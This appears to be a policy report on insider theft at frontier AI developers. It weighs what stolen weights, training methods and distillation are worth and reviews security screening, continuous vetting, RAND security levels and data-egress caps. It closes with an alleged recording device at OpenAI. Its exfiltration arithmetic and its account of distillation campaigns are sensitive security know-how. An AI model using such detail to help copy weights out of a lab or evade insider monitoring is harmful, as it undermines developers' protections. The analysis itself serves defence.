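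For fraud and most other crime, a free model with its safeguards removed is usually good enough, and criminals can get one without bribing an engineer. Hacking may be an exception. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A gang that makes tens of millions of dollars from ransoms could profit from a better tool, but buying a stolen model would also attract the attention of intelligence agencies, which gangs normally try to avoid.

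People acting on ideology seldom buy stolen weights or research. They are more likely to be the insider or to publish what someone else has taken. Banerjee mentions activists who believe AI models should be open to all, but considers a theft by them very unlikely. The older leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's model both ended with someone posting the weights for free.

Nevo worries most about people who would use a stolen model to do something terrible, such as terrorists who want a biological weapon. Terrorists would have trouble paying millions of dollars for a model or hiring engineers to run it, though an insider who shared their beliefs might not ask for money. Once the weights are free online, nobody will pay for them, so an insider who hopes to sell has to worry that someone else will release them first.

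### Arrow's problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Honest inventors can avoid this problem with patents, which let them publish an idea and still charge for its use, or with confidentiality agreements. A thief can't use either because the courts won't enforce the deal.

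The problem is worst for short secrets. A training method that takes three sentences to describe is worthless to its seller once the buyer has heard it, and a seller who only hints at it sounds like a fraud. Weights are somewhat easier to evaluate, since a buyer can judge a model by its answers. But anyone with an account can get answers from a model already on sale, so good answers don't prove that the seller has the weights. The possibility that the offer is a trap set by a security service lowers r further.

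States have advantages over other buyers of stolen weights or research. An intelligence service can ask its own scientists to assess a sample, and can afford to pay for several worthless offers to get a good one. It also has a reason to treat a seller fairly, because it expects to recruit other sources, who may hear if it doesn't. A company that pays for a fake can't complain to anyone, and if the goods are real, it has committed a crime.

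Selling in stages, as Toebbe and Williams both tried to do, means neither side risks very much at once. But it also takes longer, which gives the insider more chances to be caught. If each exchange carried a 3 per cent chance of discovery, ten exchanges would carry a 26 per cent chance.

Hiring avoids the problem more completely, because an employer doesn't have to judge the secret before paying for it. It pays a monthly salary and can dismiss someone who turns out to know nothing useful. The contract is legal, and most of what the new employee brings may be legitimate skill. Ding's prospective employer never had to put a price on any document. An employer can also claim later that it only wanted the person, which is often true.

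### Free models as a substitute

Stolen proprietary weights are worth less as open-weight models, which anyone can download, get better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

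Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can finish. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 against American models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a separate comparison of hacking ability in *The Epoch Brief*.

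| Measured by | Basis of comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine tests | About 8 months |

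In the earlier example, the difference between three and eight months tripled the maximum price. A buyer who wants a model for hacking should therefore be willing to pay for a longer lead than one who wants it for office work.

All these figures probably understate the lead a thief could get. They measure how long ago proprietary models were as good as today's open-weight ones, but open-weight models may take longer than that to match today's best proprietary models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index on 3 December, and Kimi scored 337. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. An unreleased model is the most valuable one to steal, but fewer employees usually have access to it.

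### Distillation as a substitute

A developer can also get some of a rival's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of the rival's model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive question.

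On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies believe the companies gained restricted abilities faster and more cheaply than they otherwise could have. The agencies also took the scale of the effort as a sign that distillation is a critical part of Chinese industrial policy, according to CyberScoop.

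They accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use the method (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

Distillation looks cheap compared with a large bribe. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. At an assumed average of 10 cents per exchange, this would cost $1.6 million. The laboratories also faced little risk of prison and didn't have to trust a stranger.

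Reuters points out that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A White House adviser said in April that the copies are less capable but sell for less (the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data.

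Distillation, a substitute for stolen weights, is getting harder. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that GLM-5.5 is behind schedule partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips abroad.

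These measures could make insiders more valuable. If Chinese open-weight models fall further behind, t grows and a stolen model keeps its advantage longer. A company short of chips would also gain more from a method that saves computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood listed espionage and distillation together as ways for China to obtain American AI capabilities. A buyer who loses one may turn to the other, though no public evidence shows that this has happened. Blocking distillation is still worthwhile for developers, but if it works, they should expect more approaches to their staff.

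### Selling methods instead of models

An algorithmic insight is worth most to someone who already spends heavily on training. If a stolen method cut the computing power needed for a given result by a fifth, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $200 million in the first year, while a university laboratory that spends $1 million would save $200,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without the means to use a training recipe could still pass it on to someone better equipped.

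Few organizations would buy research insights, but those that would are wealthy, and most are already hiring. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to anyone who knew the secrets. According to Sam Altman, Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses in 2025 that were large enough to make this sum seem realistic for a top researcher, though Meta may have been paying only for talent.

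Employees who leave also take their insights with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted specialists who thought that even the least capable attackers, with a budget of up to $1,000, could exploit former employees to learn secrets. Someone who changes jobs may not even regard explaining an insight to new colleagues as theft.

A thief would find it hard to sell one insight for cash. Its value depends on whether it works at the buyer's scale and with the buyer's data. The buyer may need weeks of experiments to find that out, and by then would already have the insight.

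### Which is the main prize?

A thief who gets the weights file can skip the whole research programme that produced it, and Nevo thought in 2024 that this might put an attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise be. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models, so a lead of years in general ability is hard to believe. But a stolen model that can help with a weapon keeps its value to a terrorist until a free model can do the same.

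Aschenbrenner argued that research secrets would matter sooner. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China, whereas the methods then under development could be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. For comparison, he estimated that American export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese developers. He also thought many of the secrets could be passed on in a short conversation, as people at trading firms had told him theirs could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree, because a method can improve every later model.

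He expected American developers to pull years ahead of Chinese ones if they protected their methods. In December 2026 the public gap was a matter of months. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or Chinese researchers may have found good methods themselves, with some help from distillation. If they found the methods independently, an American laboratory's secrets are worth less to a Chinese buyer than he supposed, because the buyer needs to buy only what it can't soon invent.

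Much of the disagreement arises because people have different buyers in mind. A terrorist, or a government that wants to use a model next month, should prefer the weights. A company that trains a new model every few months should prefer the methods, which are also safer to acquire. Insider sales of weights would therefore probably be rare, with a high price and few possible sellers. Leaks of methods through hiring are likely to be much more common, and far more employees could leak them.

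Stolen weights could become more valuable if models take over more of the research. Aschenbrenner was most frightened by the possible theft of a model that could automate AI research, because the thief could use it to catch up. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes research five times faster, and thinks a lagging country could use it to overtake the leaders. Such a model's weights would also be a source of new methods. Models already do a good deal of this work, but Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which none of six leading models could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards on 11 tasks drawn from its own work. The models did best on coding and data analysis, and worst on designing experiments and interpreting the results. A buyer in late 2026 would therefore still need good researchers to get the full benefit of a stolen model.

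## Can screening identify employees likely to sell secrets?

A buyer who can't get what it wants by distillation or hacking needs an insider, and employers would like to identify that person before granting access. Governments have been screening for such people the longest. In the United States, applicants for a security clearance complete a long questionnaire, give their fingerprints and consent to an investigation. According to Gekker and colleagues, the investigation covers their finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Some agencies also use a polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while the applicant answers questions. Applicants can be prosecuted for false answers on the questionnaire.

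Officials called adjudicators then weigh the file against 13 guidelines, which range from allegiance and foreign influence to alcohol and computer misuse. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, in force since June 2017, require them to consider the "whole person", including how serious and recent a problem was and how old the person was at the time. One problem need not lead to refusal, but adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An AI developer competing for scarce researchers would find that rule hard to adopt.

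### Debt, unexplained wealth and gambling

Guideline F deals with money. Its older wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), stated that people who are "financially overextended" may turn to crime to raise funds, and that unexplained wealth often comes from crime. The 2017 version adds that someone who doesn't pay debts may lack self-control or be unwilling to follow rules. Debt therefore counts both as a motive for selling secrets and as evidence of character.

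The debt conditions include being unable or unwilling to pay, a history of missed payments, persistent overspending, unfiled tax returns and fraud such as embezzlement or false loan applications. The wealth condition covers a lifestyle, a rise in net worth or money transfers that don't fit the person's known legal income. Borrowing to gamble or to pay gambling debts and hiding gambling losses are warning signs, but gambling alone does not disqualify anyone.

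Adjudicators can excuse a financial problem that is old or unlikely to recur. They can also excuse debts caused by illness, redundancy or divorce if the person behaved responsibly, and they count repayment and financial counselling in the person's favour. Sudden wealth is acceptable if it came from a legal source. Under these rules Aldrich Ames might have kept his clearance in early 1985, since most of his debts came from a divorce and he had agreed to pay them. His cash purchase of a house four years later should have exposed him, but only if somebody had made him prove where the money came from.

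Money is the most common issue when defence contractors' employees contest the refusal of a security clearance. In one case, published by the Department of Defense (2018), the government listed 12 delinquencies against a 37-year-old and blamed them partly on gambling at least once or twice a month for about four years. In another, which began in 2024, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals accepted that the applicant's foreign ties were no longer a concern but still denied the clearance over finances and personal conduct.

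### What a private employer may check

Commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. An American employer can also order a credit report if the applicant agrees in writing, and must show the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. California allows credit checks only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, so a developer could probably check most researchers. The report would show loans and missed payments, but not share holdings, foreign accounts or casino losses paid from savings.

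Other laws limit what employers can ask and when. Most California employers must make a conditional job offer before they look into criminal convictions, and federal disability law bars medical questions, including psychiatric ones, before an offer. When an outside firm investigates an applicant's character or reputation, California requires the employer to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, that the disclosure requirement can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A company that suspects an applicant of working for a foreign service would have to reveal its suspicions to them.

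Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article about AI companies' search for insider-threat specialists, reports that security officers recommend checking finances and social ties, and even using polygraphs. But since 1988, US federal law has barred most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants or staff. A company may ask an employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, under strict conditions.

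AI developers disclose little about how they screen employees. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years as its head of corporate security in August 2025. Neither fact shows how many applicants a company rejects or whether it rechecks the people it hires.

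The companies' hiring shows more clearly that they are worried. Huxiu cites the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which counted 33 insider-risk openings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine. In early 2024, OpenAI's advertisement for an internal risk investigator asked for three years' experience. Its recent advertisement for a senior investigator asks for at least eight, plus a government clearance. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security worries even before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

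### Five sellers among 5,000 employees

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, and five of them will one day sell its secrets. Its screening test catches 80 per cent of future sellers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. The test finds four of the five sellers but also flags about 500 of the 4,995 other employees, so only about one in 126 people flagged is a seller.

This is the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a test looks for, here one in 1,000. If b is the base rate, s the share of sellers the test catches and f the share of honest people it flags, then the chance that a flagged person is a seller is

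s × b ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With these numbers, only 0.8 per cent of the people flagged would be sellers. The rest would be false positives, or innocent people flagged by the test, who outnumber the sellers because so many employees are honest. For half of the flagged people to be sellers, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest employee in 1,250, and no known test of character is nearly that accurate.

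An employee flagged by the test is eight times as likely to be a seller as the average colleague, which might justify a conversation or a delay in granting access to model weights. It could not justify dismissal, since dismissing everyone flagged would remove a tenth of the workforce and still leave one of the sellers. The company could in principle investigate all 504 flagged employees. At 20 hours each, this would take about 10,000 hours, the yearly work of five or six investigators. But most future sellers have done nothing wrong yet, so even a thorough investigation might clear them.

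The assumed base rate may also be far too high. If Taylor and Snow's figure of one traitor per 100,000 people with access applied, a company of 5,000 would have 0.05 sellers on average. The test would still flag 500 people, and in 24 out of 25 such companies, none of those flagged would be a seller. Taylor and Snow's figure is a minimum, so the true rate at a developer is probably higher.

The US National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* uses a similar hypothetical example, in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test whose threshold for flagging people can be raised or lowered.

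| Example | People tested | Sellers or spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 5,000 | 4 of 5 | About 500 | 0.8% |
| Polygraph, suspicious setting | 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, lenient setting | 10,000 | 2 of 10 | About 40 | About 5% |

On the lenient setting, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a test for something rare.

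The council found that polygraphs detect lies at rates well above chance, but most of the research involved questions about a specific incident. It thought polygraphs were almost certainly less accurate in screening, where the examiner asks about unspecified past or future offences. It concluded that this accuracy was too low to justify federal agencies' reliance on polygraphs to screen employees. Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while he was working for Moscow. Under the 2017 guidelines, adjudicators may not refuse a clearance solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

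The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs may deter spying or prompt confessions, even if they detect few spies. Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI never polygraphed before his arrest, said that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him. But deterrence depends on whether staff believe the check works, and the council's doubts about polygraph accuracy are public.

### Do debt, past conduct and personality predict betrayal?

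Spies are too rare for good statistics, so the better evidence on what predicts misconduct comes from ordinary workplaces. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues (2012) compared employees' credit scores with supervisors' ratings. People with better scores tended to do their jobs better, but the scores did not predict workplace deviance, which includes theft. An employer that rejects applicants with poor credit may be excluding people who have been unlucky, with little gain in security.

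A sudden loss of money seems to matter more than a low credit score. In *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (2021), Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Tyson Van Alfen compared American financial advisers who worked for the same firm and lived in the same postcode area. Those whose homes had lost more value were more likely to commit misconduct afterwards. Like AI researchers, financial advisers are often well paid and have access to things worth stealing. This suggests that a developer should worry less about a new recruit's old student debts than about an engineer who has borrowed heavily against shares that have just collapsed. A check at hiring would miss the engineer's losses.

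Past misconduct is a stronger predictor. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) that about 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend. At that rate, they would still account for only about 35 per cent of new offences, and advisers with clean records would commit the rest. Nearly nine in ten offenders in surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners had never been charged with or convicted of fraud.

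Some employers use integrity tests, which are questionnaires that ask about attitudes to theft or measure traits such as conscientiousness. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) combined 104 studies of these tests. Scores had a correlation of 0.42 with harmful behaviour at work when employees reported their own behaviour, but only 0.15 when the researchers used company records. The lower figure accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Clever applicants can also guess which answers an employer wants. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies lessons from personnel security to AI systems, mentions psychological assessment as a possible part of a rigorous regime, but nobody has shown that such assessment can identify future spies.

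These studies concern fraud, petty theft and bad behaviour, and selling model weights may have different causes. But they suggest that even the best predictors are weak. The critical path is also little help in screening applicants, because most of its steps happen after hiring.

### Checking people again

Many spies pass every check because there is nothing to find. The US government renewed Jonathan Toebbe's top secret clearance a week before he offered submarine secrets to a foreign country. For a 2013 report, Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure studied more than 100 insider cases from government and business. Only 6 per cent involved someone who had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access. In 76 per cent the insiders had acted on their own initiative, and in 15 per cent someone else had recruited them.

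Agencies traditionally reinvestigated cleared employees every five or ten years, depending on the clearance. If a problem is equally likely to start at any time, a ten-year cycle finds it five years late on average. Continuous vetting replaces these reinvestigations with automated searches of criminal, credit and other records throughout a person's employment. The Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared workforce in 2021, and its vetting agency has reported that alerts often arrive years before a scheduled investigation would have found the problem.

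Continuous vetting is useful for finding debts and arrests sooner, but no published study shows that it catches more spies. The sailor Jinchao Wei and the army analyst Korbein Schultz both began selling information in 2022, after the Pentagon had finished enrolling its staff in continuous vetting. Public accounts don't suggest that an automated alert exposed either of them. Schultz's first payment was $200, which no credit agency would notice. Records show financial need better than greed or grievance, and they would not show that an engineer resents a colleague's bonus.

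Repeated checks also produce more false positives. If a yearly search wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest staff, and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of honest staff will be flagged at least once in ten years. Employers need a fair way to close those cases. Staff who expect to lose their jobs over a debt will hide it. Ames would have been much easier to help in 1984, when he was in debt, than in 1986, after he had betrayed people.

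Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive material changes significantly. Repeating them when access changes makes sense because, for example, a promotion to the team that handles model weights changes what the person could sell. The developer can also use facts it already has but a government would have to look for, such as who has sold shares or just resigned. Monitoring how staff use its systems is separate from screening.

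### Applicants who do not exist

Some people join a company already intending to deceive it. North Korea sends skilled programmers to find remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, and takes most of their pay. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them switched on so that the workers appear to be in the country. In July 2025 a court sentenced one helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said her operation involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

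A background check can't detect an applicant using a stolen identity if it only examines the name on the application, because that name belongs to a real person with a clean record. In 2024 KnowBe4, a security training company, admitted that it had hired a North Korean programmer after four video interviews and a clean background check. His photograph was an AI-altered stock picture. The company discovered the deception only when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and said he had not reached its data.

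North Korean workers mostly want the salary, but their jobs also give them access to secrets. In June 2025 the Justice Department said people in one scheme had obtained export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The FBI has also warned that some of these workers steal source code and demand a ransom for it.

Anthropic warns in its 2026 securities filing that it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more, according to Constantin. The company does not say how many there were or whether it hired any. It adds that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

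Impostors are in one respect easier to find than future sellers, because an impostor's identity is already false at the interview, while a future seller may still be honest. An employer can meet a new recruit in person, compare their face with an official document and hand over the laptop directly. These checks apply equally to all applicants and don't require anyone to judge a stranger's character.

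### Foreign nationals

The hardest dispute about screening concerns employees from other countries, particularly China. According to Just Security, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some officials wanted to keep such people away from the most advanced models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models for all users and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

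The argument for extra scrutiny is based more on the risk of coercion than on doubts about loyalty. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a security service can threaten relatives who still live in China. In the condition for selling, this threatened harm is C, the harm from refusing. Under the clearance guidelines, close contact with a relative abroad can be a reason to deny clearance if it increases the risk of coercion. None of the technology theft cases described earlier includes a proven threat against a relative, but a frightened family has good reason to keep quiet.

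Foreign ties also appear in the espionage data. In the 2008 edition of the Defense Department's espionage study, roughly a third of Americans who began spying after 1990 were naturalised citizens, well above their share of the population. But about two-thirds were born American, as were Ames, Hanssen, Walker and Toebbe.

Nationality is a very poor test even on assumptions that favour it. Suppose 2,000 of the developer's 5,000 staff are foreign nationals and that four of the five future sellers are among them. Flagging every foreign national would find one seller per 500 people flagged, compared with one in 126 for the imaginary test, and would miss the American seller.

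US law limits screening by nationality or citizenship. Employers may not discriminate by national origin, and they generally may not prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules require a licence before some foreign employees see controlled technology, but companies that apply these rules too broadly can face discrimination claims. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

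Suspicion can also drive talented people away. Simon (2026), in a brief on Chinese students for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and prefers tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent after the China Initiative and found in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The Federation of American Scientists argues that researchers refused federal grants on security grounds still have their ideas, and that a few might take them to a hostile government. Employees treated as suspects might similarly develop a grievance that makes it easier to sell secrets, although no study has measured how often this happens.

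Much of the disagreement disappears if employers examine specific contacts instead of birthplace. Just Security cites a defence export rule whose criteria include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. A native-born engineer with a secret consulting contract in Beijing would get more attention than a Chinese-born colleague who discloses visits to her parents. Employees with relatives in China would still face more questions than most colleagues. Employers can offset some of this burden by giving staff a confidential way to report a threat and promising that a report won't end their career.

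### Help from the government

A private employer has no access to intelligence files, so it can't learn that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign service. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* lists help with vetting personnel as one form of assistance.

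One option is to extend government clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. Gekker and colleagues also suggest a lighter version, in which officials check for links to foreign intelligence services without granting a clearance. This may suit AI developers better, because full clearances are normally open only to US citizens, and many leading researchers are not citizens. In the ranking exercise by Gekker and colleagues, better background checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. They warn that strict vetting could slow research and make a company less attractive to the best people.

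Most proposals make checks stricter for more sensitive jobs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft standard for the top level of protection on RAND's five-level scale, which should stop the most capable states. It divides staff into five levels, with basic checks for the lowest. People at the top two levels and their referees are interviewed, and investigators verify their answers. According to the draft, companies may still need the government's help to meet the standard. If only 50 people can copy a model's weights, an investigator can spend days on each of them. Screening a smaller group doesn't raise the odds that a given suspect is guilty, but it puts far fewer innocent people under suspicion.

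Developers might also include vetting in the evidence they give regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies describe their background checks for high-risk jobs and disclose employees' breaches of security rules. It cautions that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

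The Just Security proposal would let the government keep its secret information and send the company only a recommendation about access. It would also have Congress override California's disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. This would solve the problem Lyons described, but employees would lose the chance to see and correct the allegations against them. With a test like the one in the example, 125 of every 126 people who lost that chance would be innocent.

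## Can monitoring and access limits stop a sale?

An employer can't know from screening which staff will stay honest, so its other protections have to apply to everyone with access. In the condition for selling, access limits reduce what an insider has to offer (V), and monitoring raises the chance of getting caught (p).

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weights defines five security levels. A company reaches a level when its defences would probably stop a certain class of attacker.

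| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Main protections against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Personal logins and basic limits on access |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | Access according to job, with weights kept on company servers |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, few copies, and tools that let staff use a model without copying it |
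| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Approval by a second person, closer checks on staff and tighter limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Machines cut off from outside networks, with a physical cap on outgoing data |

Level 3 is designed for attackers with up to about $1 million to spend. An engineer who acts alone, copying weights and then looking for a buyer, fits that description. An engineer who works for an intelligence service has its money and specialists behind them, so stopping that person is a task for levels 4 and 5. RAND thought level 5 would take years of further work and probably the government's help.

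The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, who sometimes disagreed significantly. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. Nobody has been able to test whether companies at higher levels lose fewer secrets.

Companies have also been cautious about promising to stop theft by their own staff. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the security standard for the company's strongest models. The standard no longer covered insiders with access to systems that process model weights, the people best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

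### Which sales the measures can prevent

Limiting how many people have access works well for weights but less well for training methods. Suppose, as in the screening example, that one employee in 1,000 would sell. If all 5,000 staff can copy the weights, at least one seller is almost certainly among them. If only 50 can, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But perhaps 500 researchers need to know a training method to do their jobs, and the chance that at least one of them would sell is about 39 per cent.

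Requiring a second person's approval means a seller needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Accomplices are rare, but Walker recruited a friend and two relatives. Carelessness is probably the bigger weakness, because someone who approves 30 requests a day from people they like may stop reading the requests.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Copying out a 3-terabyte model would take 50 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but 300 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. The cap has to apply to each machine that holds the weights rather than to the whole company, because a service that sends 750 words a day to each of a billion people sends out more than 4 terabytes of text daily. In May 2025, Anthropic announced early versions of such limits and of a requirement that a second person approve access to weights. A data cap would not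 stop someone from sending out a 20-page training recipe.

Isolated machines have no connection to outside networks, so an employee can't send anything from them directly. This protects information that exists only on those machines, but not what a researcher remembers.

| Measure | Sale to a state or company | Job or start-up | Extortion | Bet or trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Strong for weights, weaker for methods | Weak, because researchers must know their methods | Strong for weights | Little effect |
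| Second person's approval | Strong for weights if the approver checks | Weak | Strong for weights | None |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong for weights, none for short secrets | Weak | Strong for weights | None |
| Isolated machines | Strong for files kept only there | Weak | Strong for files kept only there | None |

None of these measures stops a bet, because an employee who knows a launch date already has the information needed to place one. A company can tell fewer people the date, but engineers, marketing staff and partners all have to prepare for it. The company therefore has to rely on its trading policy and on records of who knew what.

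### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They found it during a routine security sweep, according to Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

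Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who came to the United States in 2011 to study at MIT and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He worked at Meta for five years and founded a start-up. In 2025 he also became a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

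Most of the evidence prosecutors have described comes from cameras and computer records. Cameras showed Alfozan near the conference room, which he was not authorised to enter, on several dates before OpenAI found the recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the rest of the complaint. On 5 October, after the discovery, he allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had allegedly left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

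Prosecutors also say he had asked an internal AI tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he used such a tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The FBI says he planned the recording partly on his wife's chatbot account (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*).

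The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He, his wife and their infant son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors suggested that he had planned to flee. His first lawyer, William Pernik, replied that the flight was prepaid and that people should not draw conclusions from Alfozan's nationality.

Alfozan is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, while the maximum prison term is ten years for stealing a trade secret and 15 for economic espionage. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone wanted the recordings. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

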